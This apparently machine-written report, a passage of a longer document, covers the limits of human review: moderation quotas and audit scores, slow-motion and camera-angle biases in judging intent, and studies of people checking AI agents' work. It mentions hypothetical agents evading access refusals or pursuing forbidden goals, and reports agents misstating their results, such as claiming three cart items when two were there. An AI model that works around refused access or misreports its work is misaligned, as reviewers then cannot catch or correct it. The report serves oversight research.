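If ten videos share 25 seconds, each gets 2.5 seconds of attention. But the alleged figures are not fully consistent. Someone who watched one video at a time, for 25 seconds each, would get through about 1,500 in ten and a half working hours, which is more than "hundreds". Moderators may therefore have worked more slowly than the limit for much of the day.

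With 25 seconds of full attention, a moderator can finish a two-minute video only by skipping parts or playing it at nearly 5× speed, which makes brief events easier to miss. Agent sessions can last much longer than two minutes, so a fixed time limit per session would be even less suitable for them.

The best-known figures for Facebook come from investigative reporting. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) described a scoring system at Cognizant, a contractor in Arizona. Moderators started with 100 points, and their jobs were at risk if they fell below 95. Newton later investigated a Cognizant site in Tampa, Florida. The target there was 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site regularly missed it.

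Facebook denied in its 2018 statement that reviewers had to evaluate a set number of posts. The lawsuits concern a different company, so the denial doesn't contradict them. A moderator with no quota may still feel under pressure if they could lose their job over a few disputed decisions.

None of these figures measures how many mistakes a time limit causes. To find out, a platform would have to give moderators the same videos under different limits and compare their decisions with answers experts had already agreed on.

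### Agreement with an auditor

An audit score measures how often the auditor agrees with the moderator, and the auditor can be wrong. Suppose each post has two possible decisions, and the auditor is right 90% of the time. A moderator who is always right would score 90% and could lose their job under a 95-point rule. A moderator who is also right 90% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the auditor's, would score 82%, because the two agree when both are right (81% of posts) or both are wrong (1%).

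The safest strategy for a moderator is to predict what the auditor will decide. A moderator who did this perfectly would score 100% while still being wrong about one post in ten. Moderators can therefore raise their scores by learning the auditors' habits, without making better decisions.

Moderators and auditors are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the people who measure a moderation system share its rulebook, training and tools. If the rulebook is wrong, moderators and auditors can agree on the wrong answer.

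Small samples also make agreement scores unreliable. If auditors check 50 decisions a week, a moderator who agrees with them 97% of the time in the long run will still fall below 95% in about one week in five. This gives moderators a reason to contest individual decisions. NYU Stern (2024) describes disputes with quality-control reviewers that take up time and contribute to a "rancorous atmosphere".

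A team reviewing agents can avoid many of these disputes by scoring its reviewers on planted sessions. When two reviewers disagree about a real session, someone should find out who was right before lowering either one's score.

### Three million decisions a day

Even a good accuracy rate leaves many errors on a large platform. If moderators make 3 million decisions a day and 90% are right, 300,000 are wrong. At 98%, 60,000 are still wrong.

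Checking every decision again at 25 seconds each would take about 2,600 people working eight hours without a break, and they would make mistakes too. A random sample of 1,000 decisions is enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points, if the auditors judge those decisions correctly. But auditing that sample would correct only about 100 of the 300,000 errors.

Appeals can reveal more errors, though people who appeal aren't typical of all users. Agarwal and colleagues show that this doesn't matter if the platform only wants a minimum figure for wrongful removals. When a platform reverses a removal after looking at the same evidence again, it admits that the removal was wrong, so there are at least as many wrongful removals as reversals, however few people appeal.

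In one example, a platform has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, but it reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were mistakes. A low number of reversals would not show that the platform had kept its promise, because it could reduce the number by rejecting more appeals.

TikTok's figures show how easily someone could misuse this method. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives worldwide totals of 175.3 million videos removed and 8.4 million reinstated, or 4.8%. For the second half of 2025 in the EU, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today, implying that 2.4% were wrong. The difference doesn't prove that the 97.6% is wrong, because the worldwide figure includes removals by people, and some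 of the reinstated videos may have come down in an earlier quarter. But it is a good reason to ask TikTok for matching figures.

An agent review team can use complaints in the same way. Suppose reviewers correctly flag 200 bad sessions but pass another 50 that customers later prove were bad. The reviewers' detection rate is then at most 80%. It could be much lower, since many customers won't notice a mistake or bother to report it.

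### What platforms report in Europe

The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large platforms to publish figures on moderation. For the second half of 2025, they had to use a common format for the first time. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for eight platforms. The figures below are the platforms' own and cover automated moderation, so they don't measure human moderators' accuracy. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were right, and recall, or detection rate, is the share of violations it caught.

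| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software missed almost half of all violations, but its accuracy still rounded to 100%. This is possible if nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that its software caught 3 of every 2,000 violations.

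Agarwal and colleagues note that the law doesn't define accuracy. One platform may have people re-check a sample of decisions, while another may count every decision as accurate unless a user successfully appealed it. The second method makes a platform look more accurate when it rejects more appeals.

This makes trends hard to interpret. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that the company's moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. The figure for the next half-year, in the new format, was 91.8%. Taken at face value, the error rate rose tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%, but a change in what TikTok counted could explain much or all of the difference.

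Trujillo and colleagues also found that platforms' reports often did not match the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. For example, TikTok reported 259 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained 169 million.

The figures are much worse for decisions that users challenge outside the platform. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so this isn't an overall error rate.

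The reports also give staff numbers. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, 41% fewer, for 189 million users. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who weren't assigned to a language, but gave no context for the number.

### Disturbing videos and working conditions

Newton's article begins with a moderator who started having panic attacks after watching a man die. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle moderators' claims about trauma. Most agent recordings show forms, code and web pages, so their reviewers should largely avoid this kind of harm, though those who watch agents handle abuse reports or violent images may experience it.

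Other complaints concern how employers run the work, which could also affect people who review AI agents. Fortune (2019) quotes Newton's finding that team leaders monitored every bathroom and prayer break, and that moderators got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. The Intercept (2020) reported that the contractor Accenture added 48 minutes to many moderators' shifts soon after the Facebook settlement. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) describes low pay, punishing targets and little psychological support in jobs that platforms usually outsource.

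These accounts can't separate the effects of pace from those of content, because the moderators faced both. The plaintiffs in the TikTok lawsuits argue that the two interact, and that short breaks left moderators less able to cope with what they saw. Strict targets could also make reviews worse by driving out experienced moderators.

### Eight tutors overseeing an AI assistant

A study published in October 2026 gives a better idea of what review work is like when the material is harmless and nobody has to hurry. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors read records of these conversations as part of their ordinary jobs and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

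Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, a minimum of 480 for all the tutors over 12 weeks. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and the tutors skipped most of them.

The tutors found the workload manageable but called the task boring, tiring and tedious. In a workshop halfway through, six of the eight complained about repetition, and at the end all of them did. They also couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The study shows that review can be unpleasant even without disturbing content, but the researchers didn't test for anxiety, depression or other clinical harm.

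The tutors also judged inconsistently. One noticed having treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Several wanted a shared standard, but Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can provide one, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. An accuracy target would have made little sense, since the tutors and an auditor would have had no agreed answer to check judgments against.

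In week 9, the researchers changed the interface and revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier feedback. Tutors could now filter conversations, share interesting ones with colleagues and receive comments on their own feedback. Seven of the eight tutors then rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. But the tutors rated the task slightly less tolerable than before, perhaps because the end of term was busy. The study had no control group, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks.

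Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more stimulating conversations. A similar filter would make agent review more bearable but the sample less representative, because dull sessions can also contain serious mistakes. Reviewers could choose some of their sessions as long as the audit sample stayed random. The team should also tell reviewers what happened after each flag, which the tutors rarely found out.

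The tutors did this as a small part of a varied job. Someone who reviewed agent sessions all day would probably find the repetition harder to bear.

### Replacing moderators with AI

Platforms are now giving much of this work to AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in June 2026 that AI did half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline is misleading, because Meta reportedly aimed for AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

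Staff cuts have accompanied the change. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that some moderation teams lost half or two-thirds of their people. TikTok is also cutting moderators in favour of AI, and some of those it fired are fighting back (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). However, TikTok's European reports show a small increase of 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, so most of the 41% fall happened earlier.

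The most direct measurement of the effect on accuracy comes from Meta. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes a company statement that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. This would be a modest improvement at Meta's scale. If people made 300,000 mistakes a day, the AI systems would still make 261,000.

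Meta employees gave the Guardian a different account, saying the AI handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts it shouldn't have. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be accurate because Meta's figures are averages, so better results in English could outweigh worse ones in smaller languages.

A company that wants AI to review its agents' sessions should therefore compare the AI with human reviewers separately for each kind of task. It should also keep enough people to audit the AI. If the same cuts remove the auditors and the staff who handle complaints, the number of reported mistakes may fall only because nobody is left to find them.

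## How replay speed, camera position and prior attitudes affect judgement

Content moderators and auditors can watch the same video and still disagree about whether it breaks a rule. With police or sports footage, people often disagree about whether someone acted deliberately. Ordinary viewers tend to see more intent when an action plays in slow motion, although elite football officials don't always. In some experiments, viewers see less intent when the person they are judging wore the camera. People's existing opinions of the police affect how they judge an officer on video, and watching the footage doesn't seem to remove this effect.

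### Slow motion and a murder video

A jury convicted John Lewis of fatally shooting a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007. His lawyer argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look deliberate, but the court disagreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016).

*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) found that people who watched violent acts in slow motion judged them more intentional than people who watched at normal speed. Its four experiments, with 1,610 people, used surveillance footage of a murder and television replays of violent contact in American football. According to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, people who watched the football footage in slow motion also thought the tackler had more of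 a plan to hit the other player's helmet and more opportunity to avoid it.

The researchers attribute this effect to slow motion making the actor seem to have had more time to think. Viewers had this impression even when they knew how many seconds had really passed, so they weren't simply misjudging the time.

To estimate the effect on trials, the researchers simulated 1,000 juries of 12 people. Chicago Booth Review reports that 39 juries would have been unanimous for conviction before deliberating if they had watched at normal speed, and 150 if they had watched in slow motion. Requiring 12 people to agree magnifies small differences in how likely each person is to convict. If jurors are independent draws from the same pool of viewers, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 imply that about 76% of individual viewers would convict at normal speed (0.763^12 ≈ 0.039), and 150 imply about 85% in slow motion.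 Slow motion therefore seems to have changed the verdict of about 9 viewers in 100. This figure is a better guide than the jury counts for an agent review team that has one or two people watching each session.

In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, letting viewers see both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. A reviewer who slows down a suspicious moment and then replays it at normal speed may therefore still be somewhat affected by the slow version.

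The experiments had thousands of viewers but very few videos. The football experiment used a single tackle, and its viewers were online participants with no special knowledge of the sport. The results could depend on something peculiar to one shooting or tackle, so studies with many incidents are a useful check.

### Elite referees and slow motion

In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite referees from five European countries to judge 60 tackles from international football matches. Each referee watched every clip once, half of them at normal speed and half at quarter speed. Former international referees had already agreed on the right decision for every tackle.

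The referees matched the panel's decision in 63% of cases in slow motion and 61% at normal speed, which was not a statistically significant difference. But slow motion made them harsher, with the odds of choosing a more severe sanction about 2.5 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6 to 3.7). The table shows the statistical model's estimates for a typical referee and a typical tackle.

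| Panel's decision | Chance of a red card at normal speed | Chance of a red card at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | 41% | 63% |

In signal detection terms, the referees lowered their criterion for a red card. They correctly identified more of the tackles that deserved one, but also wrongly sent off more players. The model assumes the same shift for every kind of tackle, and dropping that assumption did not significantly improve the fit.

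Spitz and colleagues call the shift a bias and recommend judging the intent and danger of a tackle only at normal speed. But the normal-speed decisions weren't clearly better. According to the model, referees at normal speed would give a red card for fewer than half of the tackles the panel thought deserved one. The panel could watch both speeds, so slow motion may also have influenced what counted as the right answer.

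The strongest evidence against a general bias comes from *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020). Its participants were 80 of the 100 professionals who officiate in England's top two divisions. They judged 60 incidents from leagues outside England. The original referees had treated 20 of these as ordinary fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences. The officials watched two clips of each incident, either both at normal speed, both at quarter speed, or one at each speed. They then rated how heavy the contact was, said whether it was deliberate, and chose a sanction.

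The average share of "deliberate" judgements was 0.538 when both clips were in slow motion and 0.563 when both were at normal speed, which was not a significant difference. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the test result puts the effect of slow motion between a fall of about 7 percentage points and a rise of about 2, so slow motion is unlikely to have made these officials see much more intent on average.

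Slow motion made yellow-card offences look less deliberate and less serious, but made red-card offences look more deliberate and more serious. Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion may help officials tell moderate offences from severe ones, and that football could relax its limits on using it.

It seems premature to conclude that slow motion makes offences easier to classify. Scores for ordinary fouls also tended to rise in slow motion, which would bring them closer to the scores for yellow-card offences even as the gap between yellow-card and red-card offences widened. Senior referees later agreed on a decision for every incident, and the officials' decisions matched theirs 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed, which is too small a difference to support that conclusion.

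The two refereeing studies also used slow motion differently. Spitz and colleagues showed the same piece of action at both speeds, so the slow clips lasted four times as long. In Mather and Breivik's experiment, every clip lasted six seconds, so a slow clip covered only a second and a half of play around the contact, and officials who watched at normal speed saw more of the build-up. That design resembles real video refereeing, but it is hard to separate the effect of speed from the effect of seeing less of the build-up.

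Officials who saw the slow-motion footage first rated the contact as heavier than those who saw it last, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their judgements of intent or the sanctions they gave.

### Telling viewers the playback speed

*Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) tested whether showing viewers the playback speed affects how intentional they think a foul is. A speed label should help if slow motion misleads people because they forget how fast the action was. The study used four basketball fouls, each shown at normal, half and quarter speed. One group saw the speed in a corner of the picture and the other did not, and both rated how intentional each foul was on a scale from 0 to 10.

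Viewers saw more intent at quarter speed than at normal speed. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations in the planned sample of 40 people and 0.28 in the full sample of 102. Half speed made almost no difference. In the full sample, people who knew the speed gave lower intent ratings overall, but slowing the video raised their ratings just as much.

The label may have failed because it corrected people's estimates of how many seconds the action lasted, which had no significant relationship with their ratings of intent. People who thought a player had "plenty of time" did tend to rate the foul as intentional, with a correlation of 0.57 in the full sample. A viewer can apparently know that a foul took two seconds and still feel that the player had ample time to avoid it.

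*Time and video speed perception* describes earlier research in which people had difficulty recognising that a video's speed had changed. An agent review team should display the playback speed because reviewers may not notice that a clip they were sent has been slowed, but it shouldn't expect the label to protect their judgement.

Newer experiments support the bias in more varied scenes. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) used animated stick figures in three experiments and real sports video in a fourth, each with 81 to 104 people. The animations showed fouls in football and hockey and attacks with an axe and a gun. In three of the four experiments, participants judged the actions as more intentional when the video was slower. In one of them, the effect of speed also depended on how bystanders in the scene reacted.

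The bias is fairly well supported for ordinary viewers, though its size varies. Elite officials may be less susceptible because they have a lot of practice at judging fouls, but the referees Spitz and colleagues studied were also elite and still became harsher.

Slow motion is more clearly useful for establishing what happened. In Hüttner and colleagues' study, viewers were more likely to spot the foul in slow motion, and half speed was enough to produce the benefit. In an earlier experiment by Spitz and others, slow motion helped referees decide whether there had been a foul, but not which card to give. It helped especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be wrestling at once.

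Football's rules for video review make the same distinction. At the time of Mather and Breivik's study, the rules recommended slow motion for facts, such as the point of contact or whether the ball was out of play, and normal speed for the intensity of a foul. This seems sensible for agent reviewers too, because slowing the video to see which button the agent clicked is much less risky than slowing it to decide whether the click was deliberate.

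### Body cameras and dashcams

A body camera films what is in front of the officer and often doesn't show the officer. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) tested whether this matters in eight experiments with 2,119 people in total, reported in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*. Caruso also worked on the slow-motion experiments.

In the first experiment, 250 people watched silent footage of two police shootings and of an officer breaking a car window. Those who saw body-camera versions rated the officer's actions as less intentional than those who saw dashcam versions (5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). The gap was wider for blame, at 0.63 standard deviations, and for recommended punishment, at 0.76. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, which used staged scenes of one person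 bumping into another. Both kinds of camera filmed each scene at once, so differences in the events can't explain the pattern.

Turner and colleagues considered two explanations. Viewers might take the side of the person whose viewpoint they share, or they might pay less attention to someone they can't see. The results counted against the first explanation. Asking viewers to imagine themselves as the officer did not change the effect of the camera, and neither did telling them that the officer had injured an innocent person.

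To test the second, the researchers filmed people doing clearly deliberate things, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin, and varied how much of the person was visible.

| What the viewer saw | Average intent rating, experiment 6 (308 people) | Average intent rating, experiment 7 (425 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own view, with no body visible | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| The same view, with the person's photograph and name | Not tested | 5.48 |
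| The person's own view, with arms or feet visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
| A view from outside, with the whole body visible | 6.40 | 6.61 |

The difference between the cameras disappeared when viewers could see the person's arms or feet. A photograph and a name made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that viewers learn more from a moving arm than from a face because the arm shows how the event unfolded.

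If so, part of the effect may be reasonable caution rather than bias. When the camera hides the person's arm, viewers see the cup fall but not the push, so they have good reason to be less sure that anyone tipped it over on purpose. In this experiment, though, the higher ratings were closer to the truth, because the actions were deliberate.

Across all eight experiments, the pooled correlation between camera view and judged intent was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38). This is a moderate effect, but some of the largest differences came from the staged clips with no body visible. In 393 police videos from YouTube, the officer was on screen an average of 37% of the time in body-camera footage and 54% in dashcam footage. Real recordings therefore differ less than the extreme versions in the table.

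In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois judged a real incident. An officer knocked on the window of a stopped car and startled the driver, who accelerated and crashed. Everyone read a police report, and some also watched a video.

| Evidence | Average intent rating | Would indict for assault |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73% |
| Report and body-camera video | 3.09 | 49% |
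| Report and dashcam video | 3.63 | 71% |

People who had only read the report saw the least intent but were the most willing to indict. Turner and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it. Judged intent predicted indictment only weakly, so measuring intent alone may be of little use for predicting what people will decide. A review team testing its own recordings should measure its reviewers' decisions as well as their opinions of the agent.

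### Inconsistent results from other angles

Research on how camera position affects judgement predates body cameras. In 1986 Lassiter and Irvine showed 24 people a re-creation of a police interrogation. Viewers whose video focused on the suspect were less likely to think the police had coerced the confession than those whose video focused on the detective or showed both people. Later studies found the same effect with larger samples, with experienced judges, and with viewers who had been warned about the camera.

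Studies of police using force have been less consistent. *Content and Container* (Boivin, Bernier and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Boivin and others with 231 university students and 202 police cadets. The students judged a police intervention similarly whether they saw it from a body camera or a surveillance camera. Cadets who saw the body-camera version judged the officer more harshly, which is the opposite of what Turner's results would suggest. They also thought the suspect was farther away and were more likely to say that the officer had fired too early.

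The newer experiment used three staged incidents and 216 participants, mostly undergraduates. In a domestic dispute where an officer struck a man with a baton, 48% of body-camera viewers thought the officer needed more training, compared with 27% of those who saw surveillance footage. In a park, where officers shot a man running at them with a knife, body-camera viewers were instead less likely to recommend training (59% against 72%) and more likely to approve of the level of force (47% against 33%). At the side of a road, where officers shot a man who had an axe, viewers of body-camera and phone footage had similar opinions.

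Some of these differences may be due to chance. For the domestic dispute, the researchers made 18 comparisons between cameras and reported three as significant, two of which met only a lenient 10% threshold. About two of the 18 would meet that threshold by chance alone, though this is only a rough guide because the questions overlapped.

Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *What do you see?*, found that camera angle had no significant overall effect on how 330 students rated the officer, the suspect and the level of force in a staged arrest. In the arrest, a man pulled away from the officer, fell and had a seizure. Students watched footage from a body camera, a bystander's camera, a security camera or all three in turn.

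Half the students had read a warning not to let the camera angle influence them, which made no difference either. There was no overall bias for the warning to remove, so this is weak evidence that warnings fail. An earlier study by Jones and others, described by Korva and colleagues, is more informative. Body-camera viewers rated the officer more favourably than surveillance viewers did, and a warning did not reduce the gap. People who saw both videos gave ratings similar to those from people who saw only the surveillance footage, so a second viewpoint may work better than a warning.

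Camera position appears to affect judgement, but not always in the same direction. A camera that hides the officer's body may make the officer's actions seem less deliberate. It may also make a suspect seem farther away and less dangerous, which makes the officer's decision look worse. Which effect matters more will depend on the incident.

A second recording can also show something the first did not. Korva and colleagues give the example of Sammy Yatim, whom a police officer killed in Toronto. The officer's actions appeared justified in one video but not in another filmed from a different angle, and a court convicted the officer of attempted murder. In a case like that, the second video may correct the viewer's understanding of what happened as well as any bias.

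### Different conclusions from the same video

During a car chase, a US police officer rammed a fleeing driver's car, leaving the driver paralysed. The driver sued, arguing that he had not been dangerous enough to justify the ramming. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court disagreed. Dashcam footage of the chase was public, so anyone could judge it for themselves.

Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the footage to 1,350 people. According to Boivin and colleagues, most agreed with the Supreme Court that the driver had been a major threat, but a substantial minority disagreed. People's backgrounds predicted their answers. African Americans, for example, were more likely to think that the driver was not dangerous enough to justify ramming his car.

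The footage shows how the man drove, but viewers had to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable and whether the police had a safer option. Their experience of the police may reasonably affect that decision, so their disagreement doesn't mean that one group saw the video wrongly. Viewers may still disagree about a clear recording even if they all notice the same cars and the same collision.

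Video also doesn't seem to make people set their attitudes aside. Sommers tested this with mock jurors in an experiment published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2015. According to Turner and colleagues, the jurors' existing attitudes to the police influenced how they interpreted an officer's actions whether or not they saw body-camera footage. This is a reason to doubt that recordings will settle arguments about agents.

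Korva and colleagues found that students who believed that the police generally treat people fairly were more likely to think the officer's actions were justified, with a correlation of 0.23. Those with more anti-authoritarian views were less likely to think so, with a correlation of −0.28. Separately, these attitudes account for about 5% and 8% of the variation in ratings. The questionnaire measured anti-authoritarian views unreliably, which could have hidden a stronger relationship. Students also answered it after watching the video, though the researchers found no sign that the video had influenced their answers.

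Students' attitudes to the police affected their judgements more for some camera angles than for others. Students who saw the police as legitimate judged the officer more favourably in the bystander's video, and there was a similar trend for the security camera. Their views made little difference if they watched the body-camera version or all three. This is only tentative evidence that some kinds of recording leave less room for prior opinions, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of one staged arrest, and the interaction between attitudes and camera angle explained only 2% to 3% of the variation.

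Commentary on a video can also affect viewers in unexpected ways. In Boivin and colleagues' study of a roadside incident, some viewers heard a bystander criticise the officers, while others heard neutral descriptions over the same phone footage. Of those who heard the criticism, 53% called the police response satisfactory or excellent, compared with 33% of those who heard the neutral descriptions. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Only one of six measures showed a difference, so the result may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to test commentary instead of assuming that viewers will follow it.

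Viewers may also become more certain without becoming more accurate. For the same incident, 54% of body-camera viewers held a strong opinion for or against firing the officer, compared with 38% of phone-video viewers. The park incident showed no such difference. When someone reviews a recording of an AI agent, their confidence is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is right.

### Judging what an agent meant to do

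All these experiments used footage of people or animated figures, so applying their findings to recordings of an agent's screen is an inference. Many reviews can avoid the problem because they don't depend on intent. If an agent isn't allowed to open payroll files, the reviewer only has to decide whether it opened one.

Intent matters more when the team chooses a response. An agent that opened the payroll spreadsheet because two icons looked alike may need clearer instructions, but one that looked for another way in after the system refused it access is more concerning. "Intent" here can mean just that opening the file served a goal the agent was pursuing, whether or not the agent is conscious.

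Slow motion could blur this distinction. A spreadsheet that is on screen for two seconds stays there for eight at quarter speed. A viewer may feel that the agent had plenty of time to notice its mistake and close the file, and so conclude that it was reading the salaries. But the agent may or may not have received a screenshot before the file closed. The viewer can't tell from how long the file seemed to be open, but the log can help settle it.

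Even at normal speed, an agent's timing can mislead viewers. A 20-second pause before a click might mean the model was planning its next action, or only that a web page was loading. A person who pauses before clicking seems to be thinking, and viewers may judge an agent the same way. Recording software that cuts out waiting time would remove this false clue, but it would also remove evidence that the model spent a long time planning.

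Reviewers will probably fast-forward more often than they slow down, which might make actions look less intentional. Schütz and colleagues found that judged intent rose steadily as the video slowed, so a deliberate breach could look more like a slip at 8× speed. But their animated scenes lasted between half a second and two seconds, so this is a large extrapolation. Reviewers can avoid relying on it by returning to normal speed before they judge a suspicious action, which takes little effort.

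A screen recording is most like the body-camera footage with no body visible, because it shows roughly what the agent saw but not the agent itself. If the result carries over, reviewers may underestimate how deliberate an action was, or attribute it to the software on the screen. For example, a window that opens because the agent clicked a link can look much like one the website opened.

Putting the agent's name and logo beside the video probably won't solve this, since a photograph and a name had almost no effect on Turner and colleagues' viewers. A visible pointer and a mark at every click might be closer to showing an arm, because they connect the agent to each change on the screen. The trace could provide a second viewpoint, as the surveillance camera did for Jones's viewers. Starting with the plain list of actions is safest, because an agent's plausible account of its work can also persuade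 reviewers.

A team could test this fairly easily with recordings in which it already knows whether the agent or the website caused an event, and whether the agent was pursuing a forbidden goal. Half the reviewers would see the recordings with the pointer and click marks, and half would see the same recordings without them. Including harmless sessions would show whether the marks help reviewers tell harmful sessions from harmless ones or just make every agent look guiltier.

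Attitudes to AI may affect reviewers' judgement as attitudes to the police do in these experiments. Someone who uses agents all day and likes them may see an odd detour as harmless troubleshooting, while a colleague who distrusts them may see it as an attempt to evade the rules. A team could measure how often this happens by giving both people the same borderline sessions. If they reviewed different sessions, the team couldn't tell a lenient reviewer from one who happened to get well-behaved agents.

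Telling reviewers to be objective probably won't be enough, given how little warnings and speed labels have helped. It may be better to have them write down what the agent did, with times, before they say whether it broke a rule or why. Reviewers who disagree about what the agent clicked can replay the recording, but if they disagree only about whether the rules allowed the click, replaying it won't help and someone needs to clarify the rule.

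## What people find when they review agent work

Most of the people in the studies so far were watching other people. A few researchers have tested how well people review the work of AI agents, mostly using screenshots, written traces or finished code instead of continuous video. Reviewers missed about half or more of the mistakes that had no obvious signs, and they were often confident in results they had wrongly accepted. Careful reviews took a long time, and trained reviewers often disagreed about where an agent had gone wrong.

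### Checking a computer-use agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, from February 2026, describes three studies of 12 people each. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows a written trace of its actions beside a series of screenshots.

In the first study, people could also watch the agent's browser live, take control of it, or change its plan. Each person ran three tasks at once, which were adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza order, 5 of 10 for the recipes, and 10 of 12 for the aquarium.

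The mistakes were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

These figures measure what each person and agent achieved together, so they aren't detection rates. Someone could notice a mistake and fail to fix it, or decide it didn't matter. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and called the result "probably good enough".

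The second study compared three ways of summarising a session the agent had already finished:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A citation display gave a short written explanation with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

The researchers prepared the displays by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display repeated the claim. Each person judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display.

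| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is tentative. Each display was tested with different tasks, and the mistakes may have been easier to spot in some tasks than in others. The percentages also imply only about 23 judgements of wrong answers per display, so the gap between the flowchart and the specification is six judgements.

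When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can easily give that impression, because it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price there.

In the third study, 12 new people each judged four answers with Magentic-UI's usual display and four with a new one. The new display added a list of requirements and assumptions to the trace, and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per answer and could use the web to check it.

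People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the usual one. But overall accuracy barely changed. People were right in 37 of 48 judgements (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the usual one.

The published percentages and average ratings show that the two extra correct judgements with the new display came from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display, so the new one made no difference to detection in this small sample.

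The new display raised average confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. It put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had supposedly met, and the researchers suspect that the ticks were partly responsible for the increase. Participants also tended to check the parts where a mistake would be easy to see, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

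The rise in confidence is based on only 11 missed errors per display, so it could be much smaller or larger than it appears. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes no saving. The 54% detection rate may be higher than people would achieve in ordinary use, because many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

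### Silent defects in finished code

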